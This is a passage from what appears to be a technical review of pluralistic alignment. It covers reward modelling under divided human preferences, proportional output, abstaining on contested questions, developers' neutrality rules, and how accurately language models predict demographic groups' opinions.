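The set can also be calibrated to the raters without being calibrated to the population. In the running example, it would give X a weight of 58% unless the designer first applied population weights.

The paper also proves that a designer can drop outliers, functions that disagree with the population unusually often, without losing much calibration. This guards against a function that endorses what nearly everyone rejects. But a small group with unusual preferences would look like an outlier on this measure, so pruning could remove the preferences that a distribution is supposed to preserve. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) notes that reducing many preferences to a few always loses information, and proposes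 three axioms for fair representation given that loss.

### Output in proportion to support

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* applies proportionality directly to the model's output. Ideally, each reply would appear as often as people rank it first. Picking a person at random and giving their favourite reply would achieve this exactly, a rule that voting theorists call random dictatorship. But pairwise votes don't reveal favourites. They only set limits: if 60% of people prefer Z to X, no more than 40% can like X best. The method therefore takes each reply's worst head-to-head result as a cap, and sets the output in proportion to the caps:

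$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

With only X and Y, the caps are 49.25% and 50.75%, so the output matches the split exactly. With Z added, the caps for X, Y and Z are 40%, 35% and 60%. These add up to 135%, so the model writes X 30% of the time, Y 26% and Z 44%.

The paper proves that the rule satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: a reply never becomes less likely because people rank it higher.
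- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one reply to another, the policy favours it.
- Population-proportional alignment: each reply gets at least a certain fraction of its share of favourites. In the example with Z, that fraction is 1/1.35, or 74%.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with population share $w$ can't raise its favourite above $(w+1)/2$ of the output by misreporting its preferences.

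The limit on manipulation is loose because a group with 20% of the population could in theory reach 60%. But standard RLHF and NLHF don't satisfy either of the last two axioms in any form.

Proportional output is less popular on average. The paper also proves that no rule can guarantee proportionality and always choose a reply that beats every other head to head. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's recommendations beat a random film 78% of the time, but RLHF never recommended some films that had supporters. The proportional rule's recommendations beat a random film 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its share of favourites. The designer can adjust one parameter to choose a point between these extremes.

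The evidence from language models is weaker. A small Qwen model showed the same trade-off on questions about favourite colours, with simulated preferences. In the tests on general instructions, GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the replies. For preferences about style, the type of reply furthest below its share received 50% of that share under proportional training, up from 38%, while the win rate against the original model fell from 84.8% to 84.0%. For preferences about level of expertise, the fraction of its share that the lowest type received hardly changed.

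### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

The votes on X, Y and Z could have come from a very different population. Suppose 60% of people like Z best, 35% like it least, and the other 5% put X first, Z second and Y last. Z still beats X by 60 to 40 and Y by 65 to 35, and support for X over Y can still be 49.25%. In the original population, though, Z was a compromise that nobody ranked last. A designer who has only anonymous pairwise votes can't tell these populations apart, and so can't fully recover the size of each camp.

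Votes also don't show how strongly people feel. As the Bradley-Terry example showed, two firm camps and a population of nearly undecided people can produce the same total. The difference matters because undecided people would be content with either reply.

Shirali and colleagues prove that collecting more votes can't solve this problem. If we multiply everyone's rewards by ten in any population, then add indifferent people until they make up 90% of the total, the average reward for each reply stays the same, but at least nine in ten votes become coin flips. As the multiplier and the share of indifferent people grow together, the votes on every pair of replies approach 50–50, whatever the average rewards were. So no method can reliably rank replies by average reward from anonymous votes alone.

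Tracking which votes came from the same person makes it much easier to distinguish disagreement between people from individual indecision. Suppose we could ask everyone to choose between X and Y twice, without their remembering the first answer. Let $p$ be the share of votes for X, and $J$ the share of people who choose X both times. The variance between people in their chance of choosing X is then $J - p^2$. If people are split into two firm camps, everyone repeats their choice, so $J = p = 0.4925$ and the variance is about 0.25. If everyone is equally undecided, $J = p^2$ and the variance is zero. Shirali and colleagues estimate $J$ by training a model on pairs of votes from the same person, which needn't concern the same question. The dataset only needs an anonymous code for each rater.

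A designer can learn more by asking every type of user about every pair. When all types agree, the odds that they favour $y_1$ over $y_2$ equal $e$ raised to the sum of their score gaps, so unanimous votes reveal the average reward. In an experiment with three simulated types who wanted different lengths of text, training on unanimous votes raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But this method discards every split vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on the votes and reliably finds the best policy must also discard split votes. To use all the votes, a designer would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

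### From a distribution to a reply

Once the reward holds a distribution, the designer still has to decide what the model should write. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims.

| Aim | In the running example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism: cover the views | One reply presents the case for both X and Y | Does the reply include the views people hold, and only those? |
| Steerable pluralism: follow a stated view | The user states a preference and gets X or Y accordingly | Does the reply move toward what people with that view want? |
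| Distributional pluralism: match the shares | The model writes X 49.25% of the time and Y 50.75% | How far are the model's frequencies from people's? |

A designer can train a language model on each reward function in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. The system can then present or combine all the models' answers, use the one that best fits the user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the functions' weights. According to the paper, random selection is most valuable in creative work and recommendations, where variety is itself useful.

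Votes between X and Y don't show whether people would like a reply that covers both views, because that would be a new reply, as Z was. Following users' stated views could satisfy everyone who states one, whereas even perfect knowledge of users' groups satisfied only 67.25% of users in the example. The system also needs a default for users who state no view.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both an aim and the people who defined success. Counting each combination of the two that a paper tested, 18 tests concerned matching shares, 16 concerned following a stated view and only 4 concerned covering views. None of those four checked coverage for a particular country or demographic group. A model could therefore pass them while describing a group's position in a way its members would reject.

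Tests of matching can also overlook minority answers. The usual measure, total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences between two sets of shares and halves the result. If 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, even though the output omits an answer that one person in ten chose.

### The case for matching shares

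In the running example, matching the shares satisfies slightly fewer people than always writing Y. The share of people who get the reply they prefer is

$$0.4925^2 + 0.5075^2 \approx 50.0\%,$$

compared with 50.75% for Y alone. With larger majorities the loss grows, up to a maximum of 12.5 points when opinion divides 75 to 25. The case for matching therefore has to rest on fairness.

Always writing Y satisfies 35% of group A and 70% of group B, while matching the shares satisfies 49.8% and 50.3%. The worst-group objective gives a similar result here, but matching the shares also responds to group size. If group B were 1% of the population, matching the shares would mean writing X about 65% of the time instead of half, which would satisfy 54% of group A and 44% of group B. Matching the shares is a compromise between majority rule and equal treatment of groups. It also helps people who are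 often narrowly outvoted, since they would get the option they prefer about half the time on close questions instead of never.

A proportional policy also limits the damage from skew. In the example, it would write X 58% of the time with the skewed raters and 54% of the time with the exaggerating model's reweighted predictions, instead of 49.25%. A policy that always writes the most popular reply would switch entirely from Y to X in both cases.

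Proportional output does not reflect how much people care, however. If 20% of the college chatbot's users wanted to read about Pell Grants, it would mention them in 20% of its replies, and four in five low-income students would miss the information. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about random dictatorship. The rule gives people no reason to misreport their preferences and follows unanimous ones, but when preferences point in many different directions, it can satisfy a majority's weak preferences while greatly harming a minority. Random choice may also seem arbitrary to users, who could ask the same question twice and get opposite answers.

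### Prejudice and predicted shares

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that opinions partly reflect existing inequalities, so a model that copies their distribution may reproduce bias and exclusion. If 30% of a population preferred replies that demean an ethnic minority, a proportional model would write such replies 30% of the time. A model that followed the majority would never write them in that case, but it would always write them if the share rose to 51%. Neither approach protects the minority, so the designer has to exclude some replies before counting anyone's preferences.

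Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A model that estimates public opinion should report the 30%, but a chatbot needn't act on it. Shirali and colleagues warn against the reverse mistake of treating a policy trained on preferences as a statement of what the public wants, when it is a tool for making decisions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also accepts that calibration may be the wrong aim on highly contested topics, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

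*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* also points out that someone has to decide whose distribution to match, and that distributions change over time. Naming the reference population and dating the figures makes both problems visible but does not solve them.

If a model predicted the distribution, demographic skew returns in a new form. A reader of the exaggerating model's split, 90% against 10%, would conclude that nearly everyone in group A disagrees with nearly everyone in group B. Reward functions fitted to the model's predictions for each group would contain the same exaggeration.

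Flattening disagreement is just as damaging, because it leaves none to preserve. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that language models trained on people's judgments of how to divide resources fairly improved mainly by converging on the most common answer, and did not learn to match the full range of judgments.

Better prediction methods can reduce these errors. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a system that predicts answers for many demographic groups, allows for variation within each, and combines them into an estimate for the whole population. Across four language models, its estimates were 8% to 26% closer to real survey distributions than those of an earlier system, Modular Pluralism. On one of the two test sets, allowing for variation within groups mattered more than any other part of the method. But the tests cover only combinations of question and group that have survey answers,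 and according to the paper, the method doesn't eliminate the harm of misrepresenting people.

The estimate also depends on how the designer obtains it. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the probabilities a model assigns to each option, the answers it gives over many samples, and the percentages it reports when asked are three different quantities. A designer who uses any of them should correct the shares with human answers where possible, and should mark which figures in the published split came from people and which came from a model.

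## Declining to predict contested preferences

Each approach so far requires an estimate of what people prefer. When a preference is contested, a designer can instead leave the model's prediction out of the reward.

The best argument for declining to predict is that picking the winner of a close question takes many human answers and achieves little. In the running example, Y suits 50.75% of the population and X suits 49.25%. A perfect prediction is only 1.5 points better than the worst one, and it still gives nearly half the population the reply that doesn't suit them. By the earlier calculation, the designer would need about 17,000 human answers to tell which reply leads, but far fewer to learn that the question is close. If the designer asks 100 people chosen at random, the share who prefer X will fall between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. The system can then ask the user or set out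 both options, neither of which requires knowing the winner.

### Forms of declining

A designer can decline in five ways, and each leaves the choice between X and Y to something different.

| Form | What the designer does | What settles the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Leaves it out of the training data | Patterns from other pairs, and the reward model's existing leanings |
| Score a tie | Trains the two scores to be equal | The original language model's habits |
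| Ask the user | Rewards a question | The user's answer |
| Describe the views | Rewards a reply that covers both | The reader, guided by the model's summary |
| Apply a written rule | Scores replies by how well they follow the rule | The people who wrote the rule |

The first two look alike but work differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual preference dataset as a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, which leaves no place for a tie. A designer can get around this by entering the pair twice, once in each order. If $\Delta$ is the score of X minus the score of Y, the average loss is then

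$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = 0$. Training therefore pulls the two scores together.

Dropping the pair has no such effect. If the language model writes X or Y, the reward model will still score it, based on what it learned from other data. Suppose X is longer and raters usually liked longer replies, so that X scores 0.3 higher. With $\beta = 10$, as in the earlier illustration, a model that used to write both equally often would write X 95% of the time, even though the data included nobody's opinion of X and Y.

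It makes more sense to drop answers that reveal little. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that designers should sort answers by how firm the underlying preference is before combining them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots use stored memories, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. In a truly contested case, however, both camps would repeat their choices, so dropping the pair of replies would discard real opinions.

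### Why raters disagree and how reward models respond

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied paired replies from MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of MultiPref's cases and 44% of HelpSteer2's. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies, which some raters may miss or forgive, to 14% and 24%. So much of the disagreement was about taste, and most of it was not due to carelessness. A user could settle many of these cases with a single setting for short or long answers. The categories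 record why raters disagreed but not who they were, so they don't show how far the disagreement follows demographic lines.

Ordinary reward models scored pairs of replies almost as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. One model was trained on raters' combined scores to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most called a tie. Training on each rater's answer separately did not fix this. An AI judge did no better on MultiPref, where it named a winner for 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

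To detect divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done. The new version also learns from how strongly raters felt. A score difference below 0.5 stands for a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 for a slight preference, and anything larger for a strong one. (These fixed cut-offs also give the spread a definite size, which simple choices between pairs leave open.) For two replies A and B, the model then calculates

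$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda\,(s_A + s_B),$$

where the researchers chose $\lambda$ using 500 separate examples. A low value means that the average scores are close compared with the spread of opinion, so the pair is probably divided.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen pair of responses that raters disagreed about as more divided than a pair they agreed about. Guessing would get 50%. Ordinary reward models got 40% to 49% when the researchers treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement, so close scores were no evidence of it. The new version reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while a model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

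These detectors are an improvement, but even the best one gets more than a third of the comparisons wrong. It is accurate enough to choose which pairs people should review first, but not to decide on its own when a reward model should abstain. The reward models in these tests date from 2024, and later ones may do better. Fang and colleagues trained their 2026 models partly on the same two collections, and the spread those models predict could also serve as a detector.

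### Testing a threshold

A simpler rule is to abstain whenever predicted support for a reply is between 40% and 60%. The running example shows how much the decision to abstain depends on the prediction.

| Estimate | Support for X | Flagged as contested? |
|---|---|---|
| True share of the population | 49.25% | Yes |
| Raters, unweighted | 58% | Yes |
| Exaggerating model, weighted by population | 54% | Yes |
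| Exaggerating model, weighted by raters | 74% | No |
| Population-weighted prediction, corrected with the skewed raters' answers | 38% | No |

Either fault alone leaves the estimate inside the range, but together they push it outside, because the rater pool gives too much weight to the group whose support for X the model overstates. The system would therefore predict a clear majority for X and fail to flag the question as contested. A designer could widen the range to include 74%, but the system would then also treat as contested many questions on which three-quarters of people really agree.

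A model can also hide disagreement by predicting nearly the same answer for everyone. For example, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, so a rule of abstaining only when predictions are divided would not have treated his approval as contested. Such a rule fails where demographic skew is worst, which is where abstaining would be most useful.

The remedy is to look for disagreement among people, but a handful of votes is not enough. With four raters, measured support falls between 40% and 60% only when they split two–two. The question of X against Y would split that way 37% of the time, and a question on which 80% of people agree would do so 15% of the time. A hundred answers from a random sample would make the test reliable for questions this close. At $1 an answer, testing 10,000 prompts would cost $1 million, so a designer would probably test topics instead of individual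 prompts. Questions with true support near 40% or 60% would remain hard to classify, but mistakes there would matter little because these are borderline cases for abstaining.

### What fills the gap

Once the designer has flagged a case, scoring it as a tie sounds neutral. The formula for the end point of training shows that it isn't. If every reply to a prompt gets the same reward $c$, then

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta c}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta c}} = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

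The factor $e^{\beta c}$ cancels, and the best model under this reward is the one that training started from. When only X and Y are tied and other replies score differently, the odds between X and Y still stay as they were, because the gap between their scores is zero. Any skew in the original model therefore survives, however hard the reward pulls. (In practice, training on other prompts can shift the replies to this one, but not in a direction the designer has chosen.)

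Suppose the original model wrote X 80% of the time and Y 20%, because its training text came mostly from people like those in group A. After training with a reward that scores X and Y equally, 59% of group A would get the reply they prefer, compared with 38% of group B. The overall figure would be 49.55%, so close to half that a check of overall satisfaction would not reveal the gap between the groups. Critics who say that silence favours the status quo are right in the sense that the tied reward preserves the model's original 80/20 split.

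A designer can cancel the inherited lean, but only by giving up the tie. For equal output, Y has to score higher than X by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(X \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(Y \mid x)} = \frac{\ln 4}{10} \approx 0.14.$$

This calculation uses measurements of the model's own tendencies and doesn't predict anyone's preferences, so it is compatible with declining to predict. But the designer still chooses an outcome, in this case an even split.

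A model can avoid choosing between X and Y by asking the user or describing the views, provided that training rewards such replies. AI judges often don't reward them. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score replies to ambiguous prompts. Replies that answered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for replies that asked for clarification. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts that their detector rated most divisive in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. In six of them a model had asked for clarification, and its reply lost in five. In the 21 cases where the question was whether to comply or refuse, the judge always preferred the reply that complied.

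Six cases are few, but the scores on ambiguous prompts show the same pattern. If a clarifying question scores only 0.3 below a direct answer, training with $\beta = 10$ makes it 20 times less likely relative to that answer. So a designer who removes the prediction about X and Y but lets a judge score everything else still relies on a guess, now about whether people like to be asked. That question is the same for many prompts, and the designer can get human answers to it or settle it with a written rule.

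### Developers' rules on contested topics

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models can adapt their tone and style to hints in a conversation, but that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's reason is that an explicit request keeps a change of stance visible. Applied to predicted preferences, the rule lets a model guess that someone likes short answers, but not guess their politics and answer accordingly.

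On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version keeps objectivity as a default. According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user prefers.

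A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comes closest to a general principle against acting on predictions. It allows the model to consider how a user might respond to more information or further thought, and to help the user reflect, but the model should not treat its forecast as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is about individual decisions, such as whether to send an angry email, not demographic groups. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to a forecast based on a group label, which contains much less information about the person.

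Newsroom America notes that the new version also tells the model to use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. A user's past political remarks could therefore still influence a reply, and users may find it hard to tell whether the model is using context or guessing their viewpoint. The Spec describes intended behaviour but not the training recipe, so it doesn't show how OpenAI scores a pair of replies when raters disagree about them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

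Anthropic applies a similar standard to politics, asking its Claude models to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Claude's standing instructions also included avoiding unsolicited political opinions, using neutral terms, and describing each side well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that people on that side would accept the description as their own.

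Anthropic tested six models with an automated measure of even-handedness. Fortune gives the scores of five: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All five now have successors. The small differences between the top scores mean little, particularly because the grader was a Claude model.

The grading raises a more lasting problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check of 250 prompts graded by GPT-5. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A system that politely evades one side's requests and fulfils the other's is not neutral, so a test of declining has to check what each side receives as well as the tone. It also has to count refusals, since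 a model that refused everyone would treat both sides identically. Fortune reports that Claude's refusal rates were low. Testing for equal treatment of two political sides also does not measure how a model treats groups whose views fit neither.

### Deciding what is contested

A rule about contested topics needs a list of them, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Changing only the reference population can change whether a question counts as contested. In the example, the choice between X and Y is contested in the whole population but not within either group alone. It would also not count as contested among a company's users if only 28% of them belonged to group A, because support for X would fall to 39.8%.

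A range of percentages also doesn't distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about values. If 45% of people preferred a reply that denied a well-established medical finding, the threshold would flag it as contested, and a system that described both sides equally would mislead its users. OpenAI's defaults partly guard against this by listing truthfulness alongside objectivity, but someone still has to judge which part of a dispute is factual. For example, economists may largely agree about how a new tax would affect prices while the public disagrees about whether it is fair.

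In its case for written rules, OpenAI accepts that these are value judgments. It argues that greater intelligence can replace detailed instructions in mathematics but doesn't determine which trade-offs to make when people disagree about the answer. Publishing a rule lets outsiders see and dispute a judgment that would be hidden if it were a threshold inside a reward model. This is a reason to publish the list of contested topics, with the evidence that people are divided over each. Publishing the list doesn't make it neutral, and the choice of topics matters because defaults "are powerful", as OpenAI says of its own models.

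### The cost of asking

As in the earlier comparison, the right threshold for asking depends on how the time a question takes weighs against the chance of a wrong reply. If the system gives everyone the more popular reply, the chance of a wrong reply equals the share of people who prefer the other one. Asking only when support is between 40% and 60% therefore implies that answering a question is two-fifths as bad as getting the wrong reply. If it is one-fifth as bad, as assumed earlier, the system should ask whenever support is between 20% and 80%. This wider range would include the exaggerating model's estimate of 74%, so it also gives some protection against bad predictions. It would be a poor range for scoring ties, however, because treating a 75-to-25 split as a tie ignores a real majority without learning anything from the user.

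A system that asked about every choice people disagree on would still be tiresome. If conversations resembled the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it would interrupt between a quarter and two-fifths of the time, mostly to ask about length and format. On length and format, the system can guess and let the user object, or ask once and remember the answer. One question can also cover many later replies on more important matters, such as whether the user wants advice from a religious point of view.

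This comparison assumes that people have a preference. If the split is close because people are indifferent, there is no need to ask them. So before adding a question, the designer should check whether a sample of people have firm preferences, for instance by asking them twice and seeing whether their answers match.

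## How well models predict what groups prefer

Correction, reweighting and conditioning all work better if the model accurately predicts how groups differ. A model can be accurate at three levels: totals for the whole population, differences between groups, and the choices of individuals. It can do well at one level and badly at another, as three sets of predictions for the running example show.

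| Predicted support for X | Error in the population total | Predicted gap between groups (true gap: 35 points) | Individual choices guessed correctly | Mean squared error for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 65% in A, 30% in B | 0 | 35 points | 67.25% | 0.220 |
| Flattened: 49.25% in both | 0 | 0 | 50.75% | 0.250 |
| Exaggerated: 90% in A, 10% in B | 4.75 points | 80 points | 67.25% | 0.272 |

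The exaggerated predictions match individual choices as often as the accurate ones do, because they get each group's majority right. As probabilities, however, they have a larger squared error than the 0.25 that would result from predicting 50% for everyone.

### Accurate totals and exaggerated gaps

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured all three levels with the same prompts. They used 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models predicted the answers of particular respondents from details such as age, education and, for Americans, politics. The models gave a single answer in response to one prompt and the probability of each option in response to another.

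The models predicted population totals well when they gave probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), their predictions were 0.011 to 0.023 away from the real US answers. When the models gave single answers, the distance was 0.056 to 0.090.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well the models predict individuals' answers, comparing them with simple statistical baselines fitted to half of the respondents and tested on others. One baseline, a lookup table, predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the US questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, the same as the best language model, and a logistic regression was right 62.2% of the time. On world values, the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The baselines had the advantage of being fitted to thousands of real answers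 to the same questions. The result therefore shows that a language model is a poor replacement for survey data a designer already has, but not that it is useless for a new question.

The models did worst on differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Across seven political categories, the share of real people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24%. For attitudes to gender roles, politics explained about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

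When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the gap it predicted between groups was typically 2.3 times the real one in the US comparisons and 2.5 times in the world-values comparisons. It also misidentified which group held a view most strongly in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the world-values ones. In 28% of the world-values comparisons, it predicted a gap of at least 25 points where the real groups differed by 10 or less. Sonnet exaggerated gaps more than Haiku, a smaller and less capable model.

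### What a demographic profile does to a judge

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models as judges. When the prompt gave no demographics, the models fitted White and college-educated annotators best. In models without instruction training, adding a demographic profile to the prompt improved the average fit for every gender, racial and educational group. Among the 12 instruction-trained models, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five.

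The average for instruction-trained models hides losses in fit for Black, Asian and female annotators, and for those with graduate degrees. The loss was largest for Black annotators. Telling a judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered its fit to that group by 0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale, and by 0.074 when the task was to rate offensiveness. Fit did not fall for any minority group on politeness. Profiles therefore push predictions away from minority groups mainly when instruction-trained models rate offensiveness. This is still a serious problem because developers usually use instruction-trained models as judges, often of offensive content.

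Occhipinti and colleagues also report how far each group's real ratings differed from the average and how far its profile shifted the judges' ratings. The gaps below are the figures for Black annotators minus those for White annotators, in points out of 100.

| Task | Real gap | Gap produced by the profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Intimacy | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Politeness | 2.9 | −4.8 |

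The same judges exaggerated the gap on one task, nearly matched it on another and reversed it on the third. They also rated offensiveness 4.3 points higher when given the female profile than when given the male one, although men and women themselves rated it almost identically.

Larger judge models predicted people's preferences better overall, but adding a demographic profile helped them no more than it helped smaller ones. A designer therefore can't assume that a model with better overall predictions will also use demographic information more accurately.

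### Evidence of flattening

Other studies find that models make groups too similar. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into more than 600 cells by characteristics such as sex, age and education. For each of four questions, they compared the typical distance between two cells' answers in the model, $m$, and in the survey, $s$:

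$$A = \frac{\operatorname{median}_{i<j}\, d(m_i, m_j)}{\operatorname{median}_{i<j}\, d(s_i, s_j)}.$$

A value of $A$ below 1 indicates flattening, and a value above 1 indicates exaggeration. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open-weight models with roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters. $A$ was below 1 in 43 of 52 tests of the models as released. The nine exceptions all concerned religious attendance or social trust.

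The ratio may overstate the flattening, because small cells of real people differ partly by chance and the formula doesn't correct for this. But the models also get wrong which cells differ most. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the pairs of cells that were furthest apart in the survey were also furthest apart in the model. Across 164 tests, which included models further trained on survey answers, the median correlation was 0.06. In 157 of those tests, giving every cell the same average answer fitted the cells at least as well as the model did.

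Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, barely responded to identity in a useful way. Replacing one group's identity in the prompt with another's brought the prediction closer to the second group's real answers by less than 2% of the model's total error, or 3.9% for an instruction-trained version. In one example, two age groups' real answers differed by 11 points, while the model's predictions for them differed by 1.7.

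Some of the model's internal activations arranged groups much as their survey answers did, with correlations of up to 0.63, but little of this structure appeared in the model's answers. Robbani then trained a simple predictor on the activations. For groups defined by age and party, its predictions were an average of 0.211 from the real answers, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question did better, at 0.133, although this method ignores which group it is predicting. The predictor improved the general prediction for a question but recovered almost nothing about which groups would answer differently.

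In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found flattening in a wider range of models. They tested 11 open-weight models on two surveys of Americans, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on one of those surveys. Each prompt contained eight of a person's earlier answers, with or without a demographic record. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin and persisted in larger models.

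### Why the findings conflict

The way researchers ask for predictions explains part of the conflict. Asking for a single answer per person can exaggerate or erase a gap between groups, even when the model's estimates of each group's support are exactly right. Suppose a model's estimates match the true figures in the running example, and it gives the most likely answer for each person. It answers X for everyone in group A and Y for everyone in group B, which turns a gap of 35 points into one of 100. If support for X were instead 65% in group A and 55% in group B, the model would answer X for everyone, and a real gap of 10 points would disappear.

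This may explain some of the inflated gaps in Chen and colleagues' single-answer results. But the models also overstated the influence of demographics when they gave probabilities, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation. Reversing the order of the options also changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the US questions, compared with 1% to 3% when the researchers repeated the prompt unchanged.

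Models also tend to match real opinion better when they state percentages than when they generate individual answers. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this by comparing stated percentages with 30 generated answers. A third method reads the probabilities a model assigns to each option as its next word. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes how these probabilities can imply a different most likely answer for a group than the stated percentages do. But da Silva and colleagues found the same general pattern with both next-word probabilities and sampled answers, although the amount of flattening depended on the method.

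Prompts can also make a model more likely to ignore the group. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, asked models to estimate how most people would judge a text, and then whether a particular person's demographics would shift that judgment. Models usually predicted no shift. When prompted to reason first about how the text might affect someone with that background, they matched real group tendencies better. Wang, Shan and Ku's prompts may have reduced reliance on labels differently, by also supplying a person's earlier answers.

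The share of variation that a profile explains can rise because profiles differ more or because people with the same profile differ less. *Answering the persona, not the person* separates the two effects. Profiles explained 3.8 times as large a share of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's answers. The ratio was 2.4 when the model's profile effect was measured against the variation in human answers. So the model exaggerated differences between profiles and produced too little variation among people who shared one. A study could therefore report exaggeration or flattening, depending on which effect it measured.

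Robbani's measure can also miss changes in a model's predictions. It counts net movement toward the right answer, so a model that responded strongly to identity but moved away from the right answer as often as toward it would score close to zero. A low score shows that the group label isn't useful, but the model may still be responding to it.

The kind of question also matters, as the results for offensiveness, intimacy and politeness show, but no simple rule fits all the evidence. The results for gender roles and banks are consistent with models exaggerating whatever people associate with political identity, but da Silva and colleagues found flattening in every test on political ideology. None of these studies varied the format, the question and the measure together on the same people and models, so nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Designers should expect both exaggeration and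 flattening, and measure them on the questions that matter.

Further training on survey answers does not reliably correct models' predictions of what groups prefer. *Population Fidelity* reports that training models toward German and Mexican opinion made them worse at matching the amount of variation between groups within those countries and left the pattern of differences almost unchanged. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) argues that both survey training and the general training that turns a language model into an assistant erase differences between cultures.

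### Individuals

Even a model that uses demographics well can learn little about individuals from them. In the three datasets of offensiveness ratings that Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

Averages over many people are easier to predict because individual quirks cancel out. If the part of each answer that demographics can't explain has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error for the average of $n$ people is

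$$\text{error in the predicted average} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

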